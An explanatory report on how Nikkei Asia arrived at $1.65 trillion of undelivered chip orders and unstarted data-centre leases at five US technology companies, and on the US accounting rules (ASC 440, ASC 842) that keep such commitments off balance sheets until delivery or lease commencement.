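# How Nikkei Asia counted $1.65 trillion of off-balance-sheet AI liabilities at five US technology companies

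## What Nikkei Asia reported, and the accounting terms needed to read it

Alphabet (Google's owner), Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle are among the largest builders and renters of data centres for artificial intelligence. They order chips and servers well before suppliers can deliver them, and they sign leases on buildings that are still under construction. These contracts commit the companies to years, and in some cases decades, of payments. Under US accounting rules, most of these payments stay off a company's balance sheet (the statement of what it owns and owes on a given date) until the goods arrive or the lease begins.

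On 21 July 2026 Nikkei Asia, the English-language publication of the Japanese newspaper group Nikkei, published *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn* (Yamada, 2026). It estimated that the five companies had $1.65 trillion of "hidden debt", more than the roughly $1.35 trillion of debt on their balance sheets. Semafor reported the figure the same morning in *Concerns grow over AI giants' hidden debts* (2026). Two days later Finterm, a company that sells a financial-data tool, published a rebuttal, *No, Big Tech Isn’t Hiding $1.65 Trillion of Debt* (Leung, 2026). It reproduced the total from the companies' own filings but objected to both "hidden" and "debt". Yamada and Leung largely agree on the amounts but disagree on what to call them.

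### How a company reports what it owes

One side of a balance sheet lists a company's assets, such as cash, buildings, servers and money that customers owe it. The other side lists its liabilities and shareholders' equity. Equity is the assets minus the liabilities, so the two sides have the same total. The figures are for a single day, normally the last day of a quarter.

A liability is an obligation that already exists on the balance sheet date. Borrowing creates one, and so does using electricity before paying for it. If a customer pays in January for a year of cloud services, the company has a liability at the end of January for the eleven months of service it still owes. Unpaid wages and taxes are also liabilities, as are the remaining payments on leases that have begun.

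Debt is a narrower term for borrowed money that the company must repay, such as bonds, bank loans and commercial paper (short-term borrowing from investors). Leung's test is that the company has already received cash or another financial asset and owes the principal, usually with interest. Some analysts add lease liabilities to debt, so two published debt figures for the same company can differ without either being wrong.

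A commitment is a promise to pay later for something the company has not yet received. The two kinds that matter for Nikkei Asia's count are purchase commitments and leases not yet commenced. A purchase commitment is a contract to buy goods or services, such as chips, servers or cloud capacity, that the supplier has not yet delivered. A lease not yet commenced is a signed lease on an asset, such as a data centre, that the landlord has not yet made available. In both cases the company has agreed to pay but has not recorded a liability, so the obligation is off-balance-sheet.

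Suppose a company orders $10 billion of servers for delivery in eighteen months, with payment due after delivery. On the day it signs, it has a $10 billion purchase commitment, and its balance sheet does not change. When the servers arrive, it adds them to its assets and the unpaid bill to its liabilities. If it then sells $10 billion of bonds to pay the supplier, debt replaces the bill. If it pays in cash instead, the purchase never creates debt. The same $10 billion can therefore be a commitment, a liability or debt, depending on the date and how the company pays.

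A chief executive who tells investors that the company hopes to spend $100 billion next year has not committed it to spending that money, and Leung found no such plans in the $1.65 trillion. The newsletter Arpu makes a similar distinction. Capital expenditure measures what a company is spending now on buildings and equipment, and debt measures what it has borrowed. An investor who looks only at those two numbers will miss the contracts the company has already signed for later years.

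Companies disclose those contracts in the notes that explain the figures in their financial statements. (Yamada calls the notes "annotations".) US-listed companies file the statements and notes with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal markets regulator, in a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of their financial year and a longer 10-K after the year ends. Oracle's financial year ends in May, Microsoft's in June, and the other three companies' in December. Companies do not necessarily update every disclosure each quarter, so a total for "the most recent quarter" can include figures that are most of a year old. For Microsoft, Leung had to combine a lease figure from March 2026 with purchase and construction commitments from June 2025.

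### Why the companies sign so far ahead

One reason is that a data centre costs billions of dollars, sometimes tens of billions. Yamada explains that technology companies often lease from data-centre operators to keep their initial costs down. In some of these arrangements, the operator provides the land, buildings and power facilities, and the technology company rents them long term.

The five companies are already spending heavily on what they buy outright. The Chinese news report *美国科技巨头AI“隐性债务”近3万亿美元* (陈, 2026) cites a market forecast that their capital expenditure will reach $769.2 billion in 2026, almost twice the 2025 amount. They are also borrowing conventionally, by selling bonds. *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an institution that serves central banks, reports that bond sales by "hyperscalers", the big US technology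 firms behind the AI build-out, topped $100 billion in 2025.

The other reason is that computing capacity is scarce, and a company that waits until it needs capacity may find that someone else has taken it. Cloud providers also sign contracts with their own customers years in advance. Tom's Hardware's *AI tech companies have ‘hidden debt’ worth around $1.65 trillion, report claims* describes how they then make long-term agreements with data-centre operators for the capacity to serve those customers. Electricity contracts can last even longer. Arpu gives the example of Google, which had to sign an irrevocable 28-year power contract to persuade a utility to build a substation, whereas an AI chip loses its accounting value over five or six years.

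The credit-rating agency Moody's warned that although leasing reduces the investment needed up front, commitments on this scale severely limit a company's ability to change course if conditions in the AI industry shift (Fortune, 2026). A company that has already signed leases on its next several data centres may have to pay for them even if it no longer needs them, whereas a company that owns its data centres can stop building new ones.

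### The claims in the article

Yamada puts the five companies' combined hidden debt at $1.65 trillion "in the most recent quarter". For every company but Oracle, that quarter ended in March 2026, because the other four were not due to begin announcing their next results until the day after publication. Yamada warned that the figures might rise once they did. Leung calculated that Alphabet's next filing alone raised the total to $2.14 trillion.

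Yamada compares the $1.65 trillion with "roughly $1.35 trillion in debt reflected on their balance sheets", which makes the off-balance-sheet amount about 22% larger. This comparison needs care because, as Leung found, $1.35 trillion matches the five companies' total liabilities, and their borrowings are less than a third of that. Notebookcheck covered a different Nikkei Asia report that also gives a figure of $1.35 trillion, but for the interest-bearing debt of the world's 1,300 largest technology companies.

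Nikkei Asia reported that hidden debt "swelled eightfold in four years". That implies it started at a little over $200 billion in 2022 and grew by an average of about 68% a year.

Yamada singles out Meta and Oracle. Meta's off-balance-sheet obligations stood at about $420 billion, "nearly triple its recorded debt", which Tom's Hardware gives as $140 billion. Oracle's reached $273.3 billion at the end of May, after growing more than thirtyfold in four years. That means they started at about $9 billion or less and more than doubled each year on average. Yamada links the rise to Stargate, a large data-centre project that Oracle is pursuing with OpenAI. Oracle leases sites for the project from outside operators.

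Yamada describes two categories of liabilities in Nikkei's count. The first covers graphics processing units (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) and servers that a company has ordered under long-term contracts but not yet received. The second covers leases on data centres that are not yet operating. The article cites "recent financial statements and other materials" from the five companies but does not specify the other materials.

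Nikkei Asia does not seem to have published a formula. Leung paid $18 to read the whole article and could still write only that it "appears to have added two broad categories". These were $821.4 billion of leases not yet commenced and $829.2 billion of purchase and construction commitments, which total $1.6507 trillion. Leung knew the total in advance, so matching it is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. But the same categories in the companies' 2022 accounts add up to $206.3 billion, and the later sum is 8.0 times that. A method is unlikely to match both Nikkei Asia's total and its growth rate by accident, so Leung has very probably found the right one.

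If so, the count is broader than Yamada's description. Leung's second category includes energy, inventory, content and other services as well as chips and servers. Some of the $1.65 trillion would then have little to do with AI, although the article attributes all of it to AI investment.

Yamada also notes that "the data includes some estimates" but doesn't identify them in that sentence. The estimates are unlikely to have changed the total much if Leung could reach it from disclosed amounts.

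Press accounts of the article in English, Chinese and Thai repeat Nikkei's figures for Meta and Oracle but give none from Nikkei for Alphabet, Microsoft or Amazon. Subtracting the Meta and Oracle figures from the $1.65 trillion total leaves about $957 billion for the other three together. Real Investment Advice's *Hidden Debt* (2026), an investment adviser's tally from the three companies' filings, comes to almost exactly that amount, with Alphabet at about $408 billion. 陈 puts Alphabet at about $250 billion and gives no source. That figure is best set aside, because it would leave more than $700 billion for Microsoft and Amazon, far above what Real Investment Advice found for the two.

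The rest of Yamada's article is about whether the companies can pay. 金融界's Chinese summary, *AI热潮推高谷歌、微软等美国五大科技巨头隐性债务，总规模达1.65万亿美元* (2026), includes the companies' argument that future revenue will cover the obligations. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon had a combined backlog (contracted revenue not yet earned) of about $1.45 trillion at the end of March. Tom's Hardware quotes Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, as saying its investments were "not speculative". The backlog figure excludes Meta and Oracle, the two companies whose obligations Yamada highlighted. All five companies declined to comment on the growth of their hidden debt, according to an account of the article by the Thai business outlet Bangkokbiznews (2026).

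The worries in the article come mostly from outside the companies. Yamada cites Morgan Stanley and Moody's on the growth of the obligations, and BIS economists who in March used the phrase "shadow borrowing" for raising money from institutional investors without adding debt to the balance sheet. Yamada also quotes an executive at a Japanese auditing firm on growing concern that the companies' actual burden is much larger than their balance sheets show, as does 倪 (2026) in *不透明融资增加，美五大科技巨头“隐性债务”达1.65万亿美元*. 倪 and 金融界 both relay the point that final demand for the capacity now under contract is hard to measure, because Nvidia and the technology giants invest in data-centre operators and AI companies, which spend the money on GPUs and cloud services from the same investors.

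### What "hidden" means

The article calls the obligations "hidden" only in the sense that they are in the notes and not on the balance sheet. Yamada calls the practice legitimate under accounting rules but says it may make the risks hard for retail investors to recognise. Others who repeated the number made the same qualification. *After a nearly 1,000% surge, the AI debt orgy can’t last forever* (Ma, 2026) describes the debts as "not totally hidden", and The Wire says the companies disclose them where most investors do not look. Leung would replace the word with "disclosed but unrecognized future commitments", which is more accurate.

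Yamada's wording is looser than the accounting. In the line under the headline, leases and GPU contracts raise "liabilities" at Meta and Oracle, but Nikkei Asia counted these contracts separately because the companies have not recorded them as liabilities. Elsewhere Yamada calls the same sums "future debt", in contrast to "actual debt". Both "liabilities" and "future debt" here mean off-balance-sheet obligations.

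Some retellings made a more serious error. The Next Web's *Five tech giants are hiding $1.65tn in AI debt* says the money is "tied up in off-balance-sheet vehicles" like those of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after concealing debts. Such a vehicle, usually called a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), is a separate legal entity that owns and finances one project. Yamada discusses one such venture, a Meta data centre in Louisiana, and mentions Enron, cautioning that its case is essentially different. But both categories in the count are contracts that the technology companies signed themselves, and Leung reached the full $1.65 trillion without a line for SPV borrowing.

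Many of these obligations will eventually move onto the balance sheet, according to 金融界's account of the article. For a leased data centre, this happens when the site opens. If demand for AI has fallen short by then, the company will have lease payments on its books for a half-used building.

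## Why an order for undelivered chips is not yet a liability

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) is the private body that sets US accounting standards. Its *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (Concepts Statement No. 8, Chapter 4, 2021) defines a liability as "a present obligation of an entity to transfer an economic benefit". The economic benefit is usually cash, but it can also be goods or services. The word "present" is decisive for chip orders because the obligation must already exist, even if the payment is due years later.

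A transaction that a company only expects to make does not create an obligation today. FASB applies the same reasoning to assets, so equipment that a company will acquire next year is not yet its asset.

Whether an order is a liability doesn't depend on how likely the buyer is to pay. FASB's previous definition of a liability contained the words "probable" and "future", and the board removed both because many readers had misunderstood them. Some thought the liability was the eventual payment rather than the present obligation. So a payment can be almost certain and still not be a liability. Conversely, once a supplier has delivered, the buyer must record the full amount it owes under the contract, even if it thinks it could settle for less in court.

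### Why a signature is not enough

A signed order is a binding contract, and most liabilities come from such contracts. But the buyer has promised to pay in exchange for servers that the supplier has not yet provided. Accountants call a contract in this state executory.

US accounting rules do not define "executory contract". Deloitte's *Scope*, part of the accounting firm's guide to contingencies, offers two definitions. The first, from an issue that a FASB task force never finished, includes any contract on which either party still has something to do. The second, from the international standard IAS 37, includes only contracts on which neither party has performed any of its obligations or both have performed part of them to an equal extent. An order for servers that the supplier has not delivered and the buyer has not paid for fits both definitions.

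Even when a buyer cannot cancel a contract at will, its duty to pay depends on the supplier doing its part. In an example from Deloitte, a glass manufacturer hires a vendor to build an inventory system over 18 months for $1.5 million, payable in quarterly instalments. The manufacturer can end the contract only for cause and owes the full price unless the vendor breaches. Partway through, the manufacturer finds that the system will lack essential functions and sends a notice of breach, and the vendor stops work. The manufacturer pays for the work done up to that day and no longer has a contractual obligation for the rest, although it must consider a possible loss if the vendor disputes the termination.

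Accountants treat the two promises in an executory contract as cancelling out and record neither. In principle, they could record both. A company that ordered $1 billion of servers would then add a $1 billion right to receive them to its assets and a $1 billion duty to pay to its liabilities, leaving its equity unchanged. FASB's framework is consistent with recording neither. Under it, a contract to buy an asset for more than its fair value may create a liability before delivery, reflecting what the company might have to pay to get out of the contract. If that liability comes from the unfavourable price, a contract at a fair price creates no liability to record.

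### One order from signing to payment

Suppose a company has $3 billion in cash and no liabilities. On 1 March it signs a non-cancellable contract for $1 billion of servers, with payment due after delivery. The supplier delivers them on 20 December and sends the invoice on 10 January, and the company pays on 10 February. The table leaves out depreciation, the gradual write-down of the servers as they age.

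| Stage ($ billion) | Cash | Servers | Owed to supplier | Commitment in the notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before signing | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Signing, 1 March | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivery, 20 December | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Invoice, 10 January | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Payment, 10 February | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

From March to December, the order appears only in the notes. The balance sheets for March, June and September show $3 billion of cash, but not that the company has already promised a third of it to a supplier.

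A company records a liability for the chips when they are delivered, whether or not the invoice has arrived. KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025), a handbook from another large accounting firm, explains that a company that has clearly incurred a liability, for example by receiving a service, must record it even if it does not yet know the amount or the payment date. Its balance sheet for 31 December therefore includes the $1 billion, although the invoice is still ten days away. When it arrives, accountants may move the amount from one line of liabilities to another, but the total stays the same.

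Equity is $3 billion at every stage. The company exchanged cash for servers of equal value, and for a short period before paying, it had the servers and owed the money.

Real orders usually arrive in batches, so part of a single contract can be on the balance sheet while the rest is off it. If $400 million of the servers had arrived by the end of September, the company would have had $400 million of servers on its balance sheet and a $600 million commitment in its notes.

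### Deposits and expected losses

An order can affect the balance sheet before delivery if the company pays something in advance. Suppose it pays the supplier $200 million at signing. The company's cash falls to $2.8 billion, and it records a $200 million prepayment, which is an asset because the supplier now owes it servers or a refund. The supplier records a matching $200 million liability. The commitment in the company's notes is the remaining $800 million.

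Meta reported in *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), the note on contracts and lawsuits in its filing for March 2026, that it had reclassified $5 billion of money market funds as restricted because of a multi-year purchase agreement. Meta still owned the funds, so they were not a deposit, but it could not use them for general purposes and expected their release only once it had met its purchase obligations. The agreement therefore changed how Meta classified $5 billion of its assets without adding a liability.

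The other exception is for contracts that have become unfavorable to the buyer. Both parties normally expect a contract to be worth at least what it costs them, but prices can then fall, leaving the buyer committed to paying more than the goods are worth. FASB's framework allows for a liability in this case, but the board uses the framework to guide its own rule-making. The binding rules, which are in the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), are narrower.

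The clearest rule concerns inventory, meaning goods that a company buys to sell or to use in making products. If a retailer has a firm commitment to buy $1 billion of servers for resale and now expects to sell them for only $700 million, it must record the $300 million loss before the servers arrive. The rule could also apply to some of Meta's commitments, which include consumer hardware.

However, the inventory rule does not cover chips for a company's own data centres, because they are equipment. Deloitte lists other special cases, including derivatives and contracts that a company abandons when it closes an operation. The FASB task force discussed when buyers should record losses in all other cases but could not agree. Deloitte concludes from comments by the SEC's staff that recording such a loss is generally inappropriate unless a specific rule calls for it.

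This is a weakness in the accounting for anyone worried about an AI downturn. If chip prices halved, a company with $50 billion of chips on firm order for its own use would normally record no loss on the order. It would record the loss after delivery, if it then found that the equipment could not earn back its cost. Until then, investors would have to estimate the loss from the notes to the financial statements.

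### What a company must disclose

ASC 440, the topic on commitments, is almost entirely about disclosure. Its general part requires companies to disclose commitments such as those to acquire plant, but KPMG points out that it does not specify what they must disclose about each one. O'Reilly's *ASC 440 Commitments*, from an accounting guide, says broadly that companies must disclose all significant contractual commitments in the notes.

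More detailed requirements apply to an unconditional purchase obligation. This is an obligation to pay in future for fixed or minimum quantities of goods or services at fixed or minimum prices. One common form is the take-or-pay contract, under which the buyer makes minimum payments even if it does not take delivery. The detailed rules apply only if the obligation meets all three of these conditions:

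- The buyer cannot cancel it, or can do so only in narrow circumstances. These are a remote event, the other party's permission, a replacement agreement between the same parties, or a penalty so large that the buyer seems reasonably certain to continue.
- The parties negotiated it as part of arranging finance for the facilities that will provide the goods or services, or for related costs.
- It has more than one year left to run.

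If an obligation meets the conditions and is not on the balance sheet, the company must describe its nature and term. It must give the total fixed payments and, where it can determine them, the amounts for each of the next five years. It must also disclose what it bought under the contract in each period its income statement covers. If part of the price is variable, the company must explain the nature of those payments but need not estimate their size.

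The financing condition probably excludes a standard order for chips from a supplier's existing production, as well as any order due within a year. A contract with a young cloud company that borrows against the contract to build a data centre is more likely to meet the condition. Even then, the buyer need not investigate whether the supplier used the contract to raise money. Much of what the five companies publish about chip orders may therefore come under the general duty or the SEC's separate rules, rather than the detailed part of ASC 440.

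This leaves companies considerable discretion. They can combine similar obligations into one figure and leave out amounts that are immaterial in total. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments* explains that a filing may also give two different totals for purchase obligations, because the SEC's requirements for management's discussion of the results can be broader than those for the notes. A total for five companies therefore combines figures that each company has partly defined for itself.

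Companies can also choose whether to show the effect of discounting, because ASC 440 encourages but does not require them to show how much of a purchase obligation is in effect interest. A dollar due in 2040 is worth less than a dollar today. KPMG gives the example of a 27-year contract to buy half the output of an ammonia plant. The remaining payments total $150 million, but their present value is $85 million. The difference between the total and the present value would be small for chips due next year but can be large for long contracts.

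A company does not include contracts signed after the balance sheet date in that quarter's figures, but it must disclose them if leaving them out would make the financial statements misleading. In its filing for the March 2026 quarter, Meta disclosed that contracts signed in April had increased its non-cancellable commitments by about $24 billion.

The balance sheet itself may refer to these commitments. SEC rules call for a line for commitments and contingent liabilities if a company has them. The textbook chapter *Accounting for Contingencies* describes a company whose balance sheet has this heading just below its liabilities, with no amount beside it and the details in a note.

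### How firm the promises are

Meta's note includes commitments of very different strength. The firmest are the $237.67 billion of what Meta calls "non-cancelable contractual commitments", mostly for servers, data centres, consumer hardware and cloud capacity from other companies. Meta expected to pay about $42 billion of this during the rest of 2026 and $48 billion in 2027. The figure had risen to $454.52 billion by the end of September, according to *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows* (Rijo, 2026).

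A purchase order that the buyer can cancel freely may show what the buyer plans to purchase, but it does not force the purchase. Getty Images, the photo agency, leaves such orders out of the commitments table in its *Commitments and Contingencies* note if they are "not enforceable and legally binding contractual obligations". But a cancellable order is firm in practice if the cancellation fee is close to the full price, which is why the size of the penalty matters under ASC 440.

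In a contingent obligation, the amount the company must pay depends on a later event. Meta reported "contingent obligations to purchase up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity" over five years. The amount may fall if the cloud provider can sell the capacity to other customers, so Meta could owe anything from nothing to the full sum.

Analysts differ on whether to count the contingent purchases. Yamada's figure of about $420 billion for Meta matches the sum of its leases not yet commenced ($182.88 billion) and its non-cancellable commitments, so it evidently leaves the contingent purchases out. 金融界's *Meta未来支出承诺增至约8250亿美元，大部分用于人工智能算力及基础设施* (2026) puts Meta's future spending commitments at about $825 billion at the end of September. The leases and firm purchases it lists add up to $810.2 billion, and only the contingent $14.7 billion brings the total to $825 billion. That amount is small relative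 to Meta's total, but including it means the two headline figures don't measure quite the same thing.

Some energy contracts add nothing to any of these totals. Meta has agreements of three to 25 years to buy clean and renewable energy that "do not specify a fixed or minimum volume commitment". Its payments will depend on how much it buys, so it has no minimum amount to disclose, though it will probably spend a good deal. Other power contracts do fix an amount, and 金融界 includes electricity for data centres among Meta's non-cancellable purchases in September. Two companies that expect the same electricity bill could therefore report very different commitments, depending on whether their contracts set a minimum.

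### When buying cloud capacity is really a lease

Technology companies increasingly rent computing power from each other and from specialist cloud providers. In the first quarter of 2026, multi-year cloud contracts drove a $107 billion increase in Meta's contractual commitments, according to Computer Weekly's *Meta ramps up AI spend as it pushes advanced models* (2026). Such a contract may be a service, a lease or both, and companies have to decide which before they apply the rules on purchase obligations.

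Under ASC 842, the US accounting standard for leases, a contract contains a lease if it gives the customer the right to control the use of identified property or equipment for a period of time in exchange for payment.

The contract must involve an identified asset. A particular building or a physically distinct part of it, such as one floor, qualifies. A share of a larger system's capacity generally does not qualify unless it is substantially all of that capacity. An asset is not identified if the supplier has a real right to substitute another one, meaning it could do so in practice throughout the contract and would benefit from doing so. Being allowed to replace equipment for repairs or upgrades does not count as a right to substitute.

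The customer must also control the asset's use. This means the customer has the right to substantially all the economic benefit from using the asset during the contract and can decide how and for what purpose it is used.

A company that buys a million hours of GPU time, which the provider can run on any of its machines, is buying a service. In a similar example from KPMG, a gas producer reserves part of a pipeline's capacity for 15 years, and the contract is a purchase obligation that contains no lease. A provider might instead install 50,000 particular GPUs in one hall, reserve them for a single customer for five years and let that customer decide what to run on them. That looks much more like a lease, even if the provider's staff maintain the machines. Many large AI contracts probably fall between these two cases, and whether they are leases depends on substitution rights and operating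 terms that outsiders rarely see.

Meta lists data centres and "colocations" (space in another company's data centre) with its leases, and third-party cloud capacity with its purchase commitments. When a contract combines a lease with other purchases, the company reports the lease part under the lease rules, and the rest can fall under ASC 440. If it has already disclosed payments as leases, it does not have to list them again as purchase obligations, so adding the two categories should not normally count the same payment twice.

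Before a contract starts, classifying it as a lease or a service affects only which category it belongs to. In both cases it is off the balance sheet and would be in Yamada's total if Leung's reconstruction is right. Once the contract starts, the classification also affects the balance sheet. For example, a five-year, $5 billion contract with equal annual payments has $4 billion remaining after one year. If it is a lease, the company has a liability for the present value of that $4 billion. If it is a service, the $4 billion is still a commitment in the notes, and the company's only liability is for any capacity it has used but not yet paid for.

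Unlike an order for servers or a data-centre lease, a cloud service contract becomes a liability gradually, as the company uses the capacity. The company may pay each bill before the next one arrives, so the full multi-year amount may never appear on its balance sheet.

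## Why a signed data-centre lease stays off the balance sheet until it begins

Until the landlord makes a data-centre site available, the tenant records no lease liability, even if it has promised decades of rent. The lease then becomes a liability all at once, whereas a cloud contract does so gradually.

This gap remains despite a reform meant to put leases on balance sheets. Earlier US rules required companies to record only capital leases, the kind that most resemble a purchase, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2016). Ordinary rent stayed off the balance sheet even after the tenant moved in. FASB issued the replacement, ASC 842, in February 2016. According to a brief from the AICPA, the professional body for US accountants, it took effect on 1 January 2019 for public companies whose financial year ends in December, which include Alphabet, Amazon and Meta.

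ASC 842 covers almost every lease longer than a year, so a tenant can no longer keep a ten-year lease on an occupied building off its balance sheet. As before, though, a signed lease stays off the balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building.

### From signing to commencement

The parties to a lease agree its terms at inception, when the contract becomes enforceable. The lease commences when the landlord makes the asset available for the tenant to use. *8.4 Recognition and Measurement*, part of Deloitte's guide to leases, says that a company must decide at inception whether a contract contains a lease, but does not recognise or measure the lease until commencement.

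The reasoning is much the same as for undelivered chips. EY (2024), another large accounting firm, describes the tenant's obligation as payment for the right to use the asset, a right the landlord conveys when the lease begins. In Lichtenberg (2026), *Moody’s flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center*, David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's, says the five technology companies "have not yet received the services to trigger this liability" and did not avoid it through clever structuring.

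A lease's commencement date for accounting purposes may differ from the start date in the contract or the date of the first rent payment. In an example from Deloitte, a retailer signs a ten-year lease that legally starts on 30 June, when its shop will open and rent will begin. The landlord lets the retailer in on 1 March to fit out the space, so the lease commences on that date and the retailer must record the liability then.

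The same rule could bring some data-centre leases onto the balance sheet well before the data centre runs any AI. If a landlord hands over an empty building so that the tenant can install its own servers, the lease has probably commenced, even if installation takes months. If the landlord delivers a fully equipped site, commencement would normally come later. A large site may also have several commencement dates, because one master agreement can give the tenant control of different assets at different times. If late construction delays the handover, the tenant records the liability later too.

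A tenant must disclose a lease that has not yet begun if it creates significant rights and obligations. Deloitte's *Hindsight Is 2020* lists the required disclosures, which include the nature of any involvement the tenant has in designing or building the asset. They also include a year-by-year schedule of payments, but that schedule covers lease liabilities already on the balance sheet. Investors may therefore get much less detail about future leases than about current ones.

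Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2026 lists $329.1 billion of leases that have not yet commenced, according to BTW Media, a technology news site. The leases start between fiscal 2027 and 2033 and run for one to 20 years, and some still depend on contractual conditions. The report does not break the total down by start date, so an investor cannot tell whether most of the liability will arrive in the next two years or closer to 2033.

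Changes in such a total are also hard to interpret, because newly signed leases add to it while leases that begin move out of it and onto the balance sheet. A company could sign $50 billion of leases in a year and report no increase in the total if $50 billion of older leases began that year.

A signed lease can become a bad deal before it begins, for example if demand for AI computing falls and the site is no longer worth the rent. When FASB wrote ASC 842, it concluded that a company in this position should apply the general rules on contingencies. But Deloitte says the board did not intend ASC 842 to address when a company should consider those rules, and tells companies to consult their accounting advisers. It is therefore unclear how soon companies would record losses on unopened data centres if demand fell.

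### How $1.5 billion of rent becomes a $1.04 billion liability

When the lease begins, the tenant records a lease liability equal to the present value of the payments it has not yet made. It also records a right-of-use asset for its right to occupy the site during the lease term.

Suppose a company signs a lease in July 2026 on a data centre that will open on 1 January 2029. The rent is $100 million a year for 15 years, payable each 31 December, so the payments total $1.5 billion. At a discount rate of 5%, the first payment is worth $100 million ÷ 1.05, or $95.2 million, at commencement. The second is worth $100 million ÷ 1.05², or $90.7 million, and the fifteenth only $48.1 million. All fifteen add up to about $1.04 billion:

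Liability = $100 million × (1 − 1.05⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.05 ≈ $1,038 million

The other $462 million is interest, which the company recognises over the 15 years. In 2029, it adds 5% interest ($52 million) to the liability and then pays $100 million, leaving $990 million.

| Date | Lease not yet commenced, in the notes ($ million) | Lease liability, on the balance sheet ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Signing, July 2026 | 1,500 | 0 |
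| Commencement, 1 January 2029 | 0 | 1,038 |
| After 1 payment | 0 | 990 |
| After 5 payments | 0 | 772 |
| After 10 payments | 0 | 433 |
| After 15 payments | 0 | 0 |

The right-of-use asset also starts at about $1.04 billion, so equity does not change on the first day. The asset and the liability can differ, because the tenant adds prepaid rent and the direct costs of arranging the lease, such as commissions, to the asset and subtracts any incentives from the landlord. In an example from Deloitte, a tenant with a lease liability of $65,328 adds $750 of costs and subtracts $2,500 of incentives, for an asset of $63,578.

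The lease liability leaves out rent that varies with use or sales. Deloitte describes a tenant with a ten-year lease that pays 2% of its gross sales and no fixed rent, so it has no lease liability. Data-centre tenants are unlikely to get such terms, because the landlord usually needs predictable rent to finance construction. But charges that vary with electricity use could also stay out of the liability.

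The size of the liability depends heavily on the discount rate. The company must use the rate implicit in the lease if it can readily determine that rate. Otherwise it uses its incremental borrowing rate, which is roughly what it would pay on a secured loan of similar length. The example lease produces a liability of $1.11 billion at 4% and $0.91 billion at 7%. A company with weaker credit therefore tends to record a smaller liability, even though it must pay the same rent.

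### Adding future leases to recorded debt

The $1.5 billion in the notes and the $1.04 billion on the balance sheet are both figures for the same lease. Anyone who adds together recorded debt and leases that have not yet begun, as in the comparison Yamada invites, needs to know which of these two kinds of figure the companies disclose for those leases.

The disclosures from Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft do not use the word "undiscounted" for their lease figures. Alphabet's disclosure for the third quarter of 2025, which Lichtenberg quotes, refers to "future lease payments". Meta calls its figure for March 2026 "lease obligations", and Microsoft's note for June 2025 refers only to "additional leases" of a certain amount.

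The figures are very probably undiscounted. Moody's described the combined lease commitments of all five companies, including Amazon and Oracle, as undiscounted, and BTW Media describes Meta's later figure for June 2026 the same way. The accounting rules also suggest this, because a company sets the discount rate using information available when the lease begins. Before then, it has no final rate for calculating the liability.

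Adding the leases to debt therefore mixes two measures. A company that borrowed $1.04 billion at 5% and repaid it in 15 equal annual instalments would also pay $100 million a year. Its balance sheet would show $1.04 billion of debt, because it does not yet owe the future interest. Counting the lease at $1.5 billion includes future interest, so the lease looks 45% larger than a loan with identical payments.

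If the $821.4 billion of leases not yet commenced in Leung's reconstruction all had the terms of the example, the companies would record roughly $570 billion at commencement. Microsoft's existing leases suggest a smaller reduction. In June 2025 it had $86.0 billion of payments left on leases that had begun, and recorded liabilities of $69.0 billion for them, or 80%. At that ratio, the $821.4 billion would become about $660 billion. Microsoft's ratio is probably too high for new leases, because many of its existing leases had already run for several years and so had less interest left.

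Discounting would therefore reduce the $1.65 trillion by roughly $160 billion to $250 billion, before any adjustment to the purchase commitments. That estimate still values each lease on the day it begins. The example lease will be worth $1.04 billion at the start of 2029, but only about $0.90 billion three years earlier.

The undiscounted figure is useful to an investor who wants to know how much cash the company will pay out, but it is the wrong figure to add to a bond's principal.

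### Operating and finance leases

ASC 842 divides leases into finance leases, which are similar to buying the asset with borrowed money, and operating leases, which are closer to ordinary renting. A lease is a finance lease if it meets any of these conditions:

- The tenant will own the asset at the end.
- The tenant has an option to buy the asset and is reasonably certain to use it.
- The lease covers the major part of the asset's remaining economic life.
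- The present value of the payments is substantially all of the asset's fair value.
- The asset is so specialised that the landlord will have no other use for it afterwards.

Both kinds create a lease liability at commencement, measured in the same way. The difference is mainly in how the company reports the cost. With a finance lease, it reports the gradual write-down of the asset separately from the interest on the liability. With an operating lease, it reports a single lease expense. For the example lease, with level rent and no incentives, the figures are:

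| $ million | Finance lease | Operating lease |
|---|---|---|
| Liability at commencement | 1,038 | 1,038 |
| Cost in the first year | 69 write-down + 52 interest = 121 | 100 |
| Cost in the last year | 69 write-down + 5 interest = 74 | 100 |
| Total cost over 15 years | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Whether a future lease is classed as a finance lease or an operating lease makes no difference to a count like Nikkei Asia's, but it does affect capital expenditure, the number that investors watch most closely in the AI build-out. Microsoft (2026) includes finance leases in its reported capital expenditure but excludes operating leases. If Microsoft signed the example lease as a finance lease, it would add about $1.04 billion to its capital expenditure in the quarter the lease commenced. An operating lease for the same building at the same rent would add nothing.

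On its April 2026 earnings call, Microsoft (2026) warned that finance leases also "add variability" to its quarterly figures because it records a lease's full value when the lease begins. For April to June, Microsoft reported $41 billion of capital expenditure, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data-centre sites. Cash payments for property and equipment were $35.8 billion.

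### How Microsoft's spending forecast fell by $15 billion

On the April call, Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company expected capital expenditure of roughly $190 billion in calendar 2026. On 29 July, she lowered the forecast to about $175 billion. According to the call transcript, the reason was a change in accounting estimates rather than a cutback on AI.

On 1 July 2026, the start of its fiscal 2027, Microsoft extended the estimated useful lives of its data centres and office buildings from 15 to 25 years. Hood said that, as a result, more of its future data-centre leases would be classed as operating leases and so would not count as capital expenditure. Apart from this effect, she said, the company's investment expectations for 2026 "remain unchanged".

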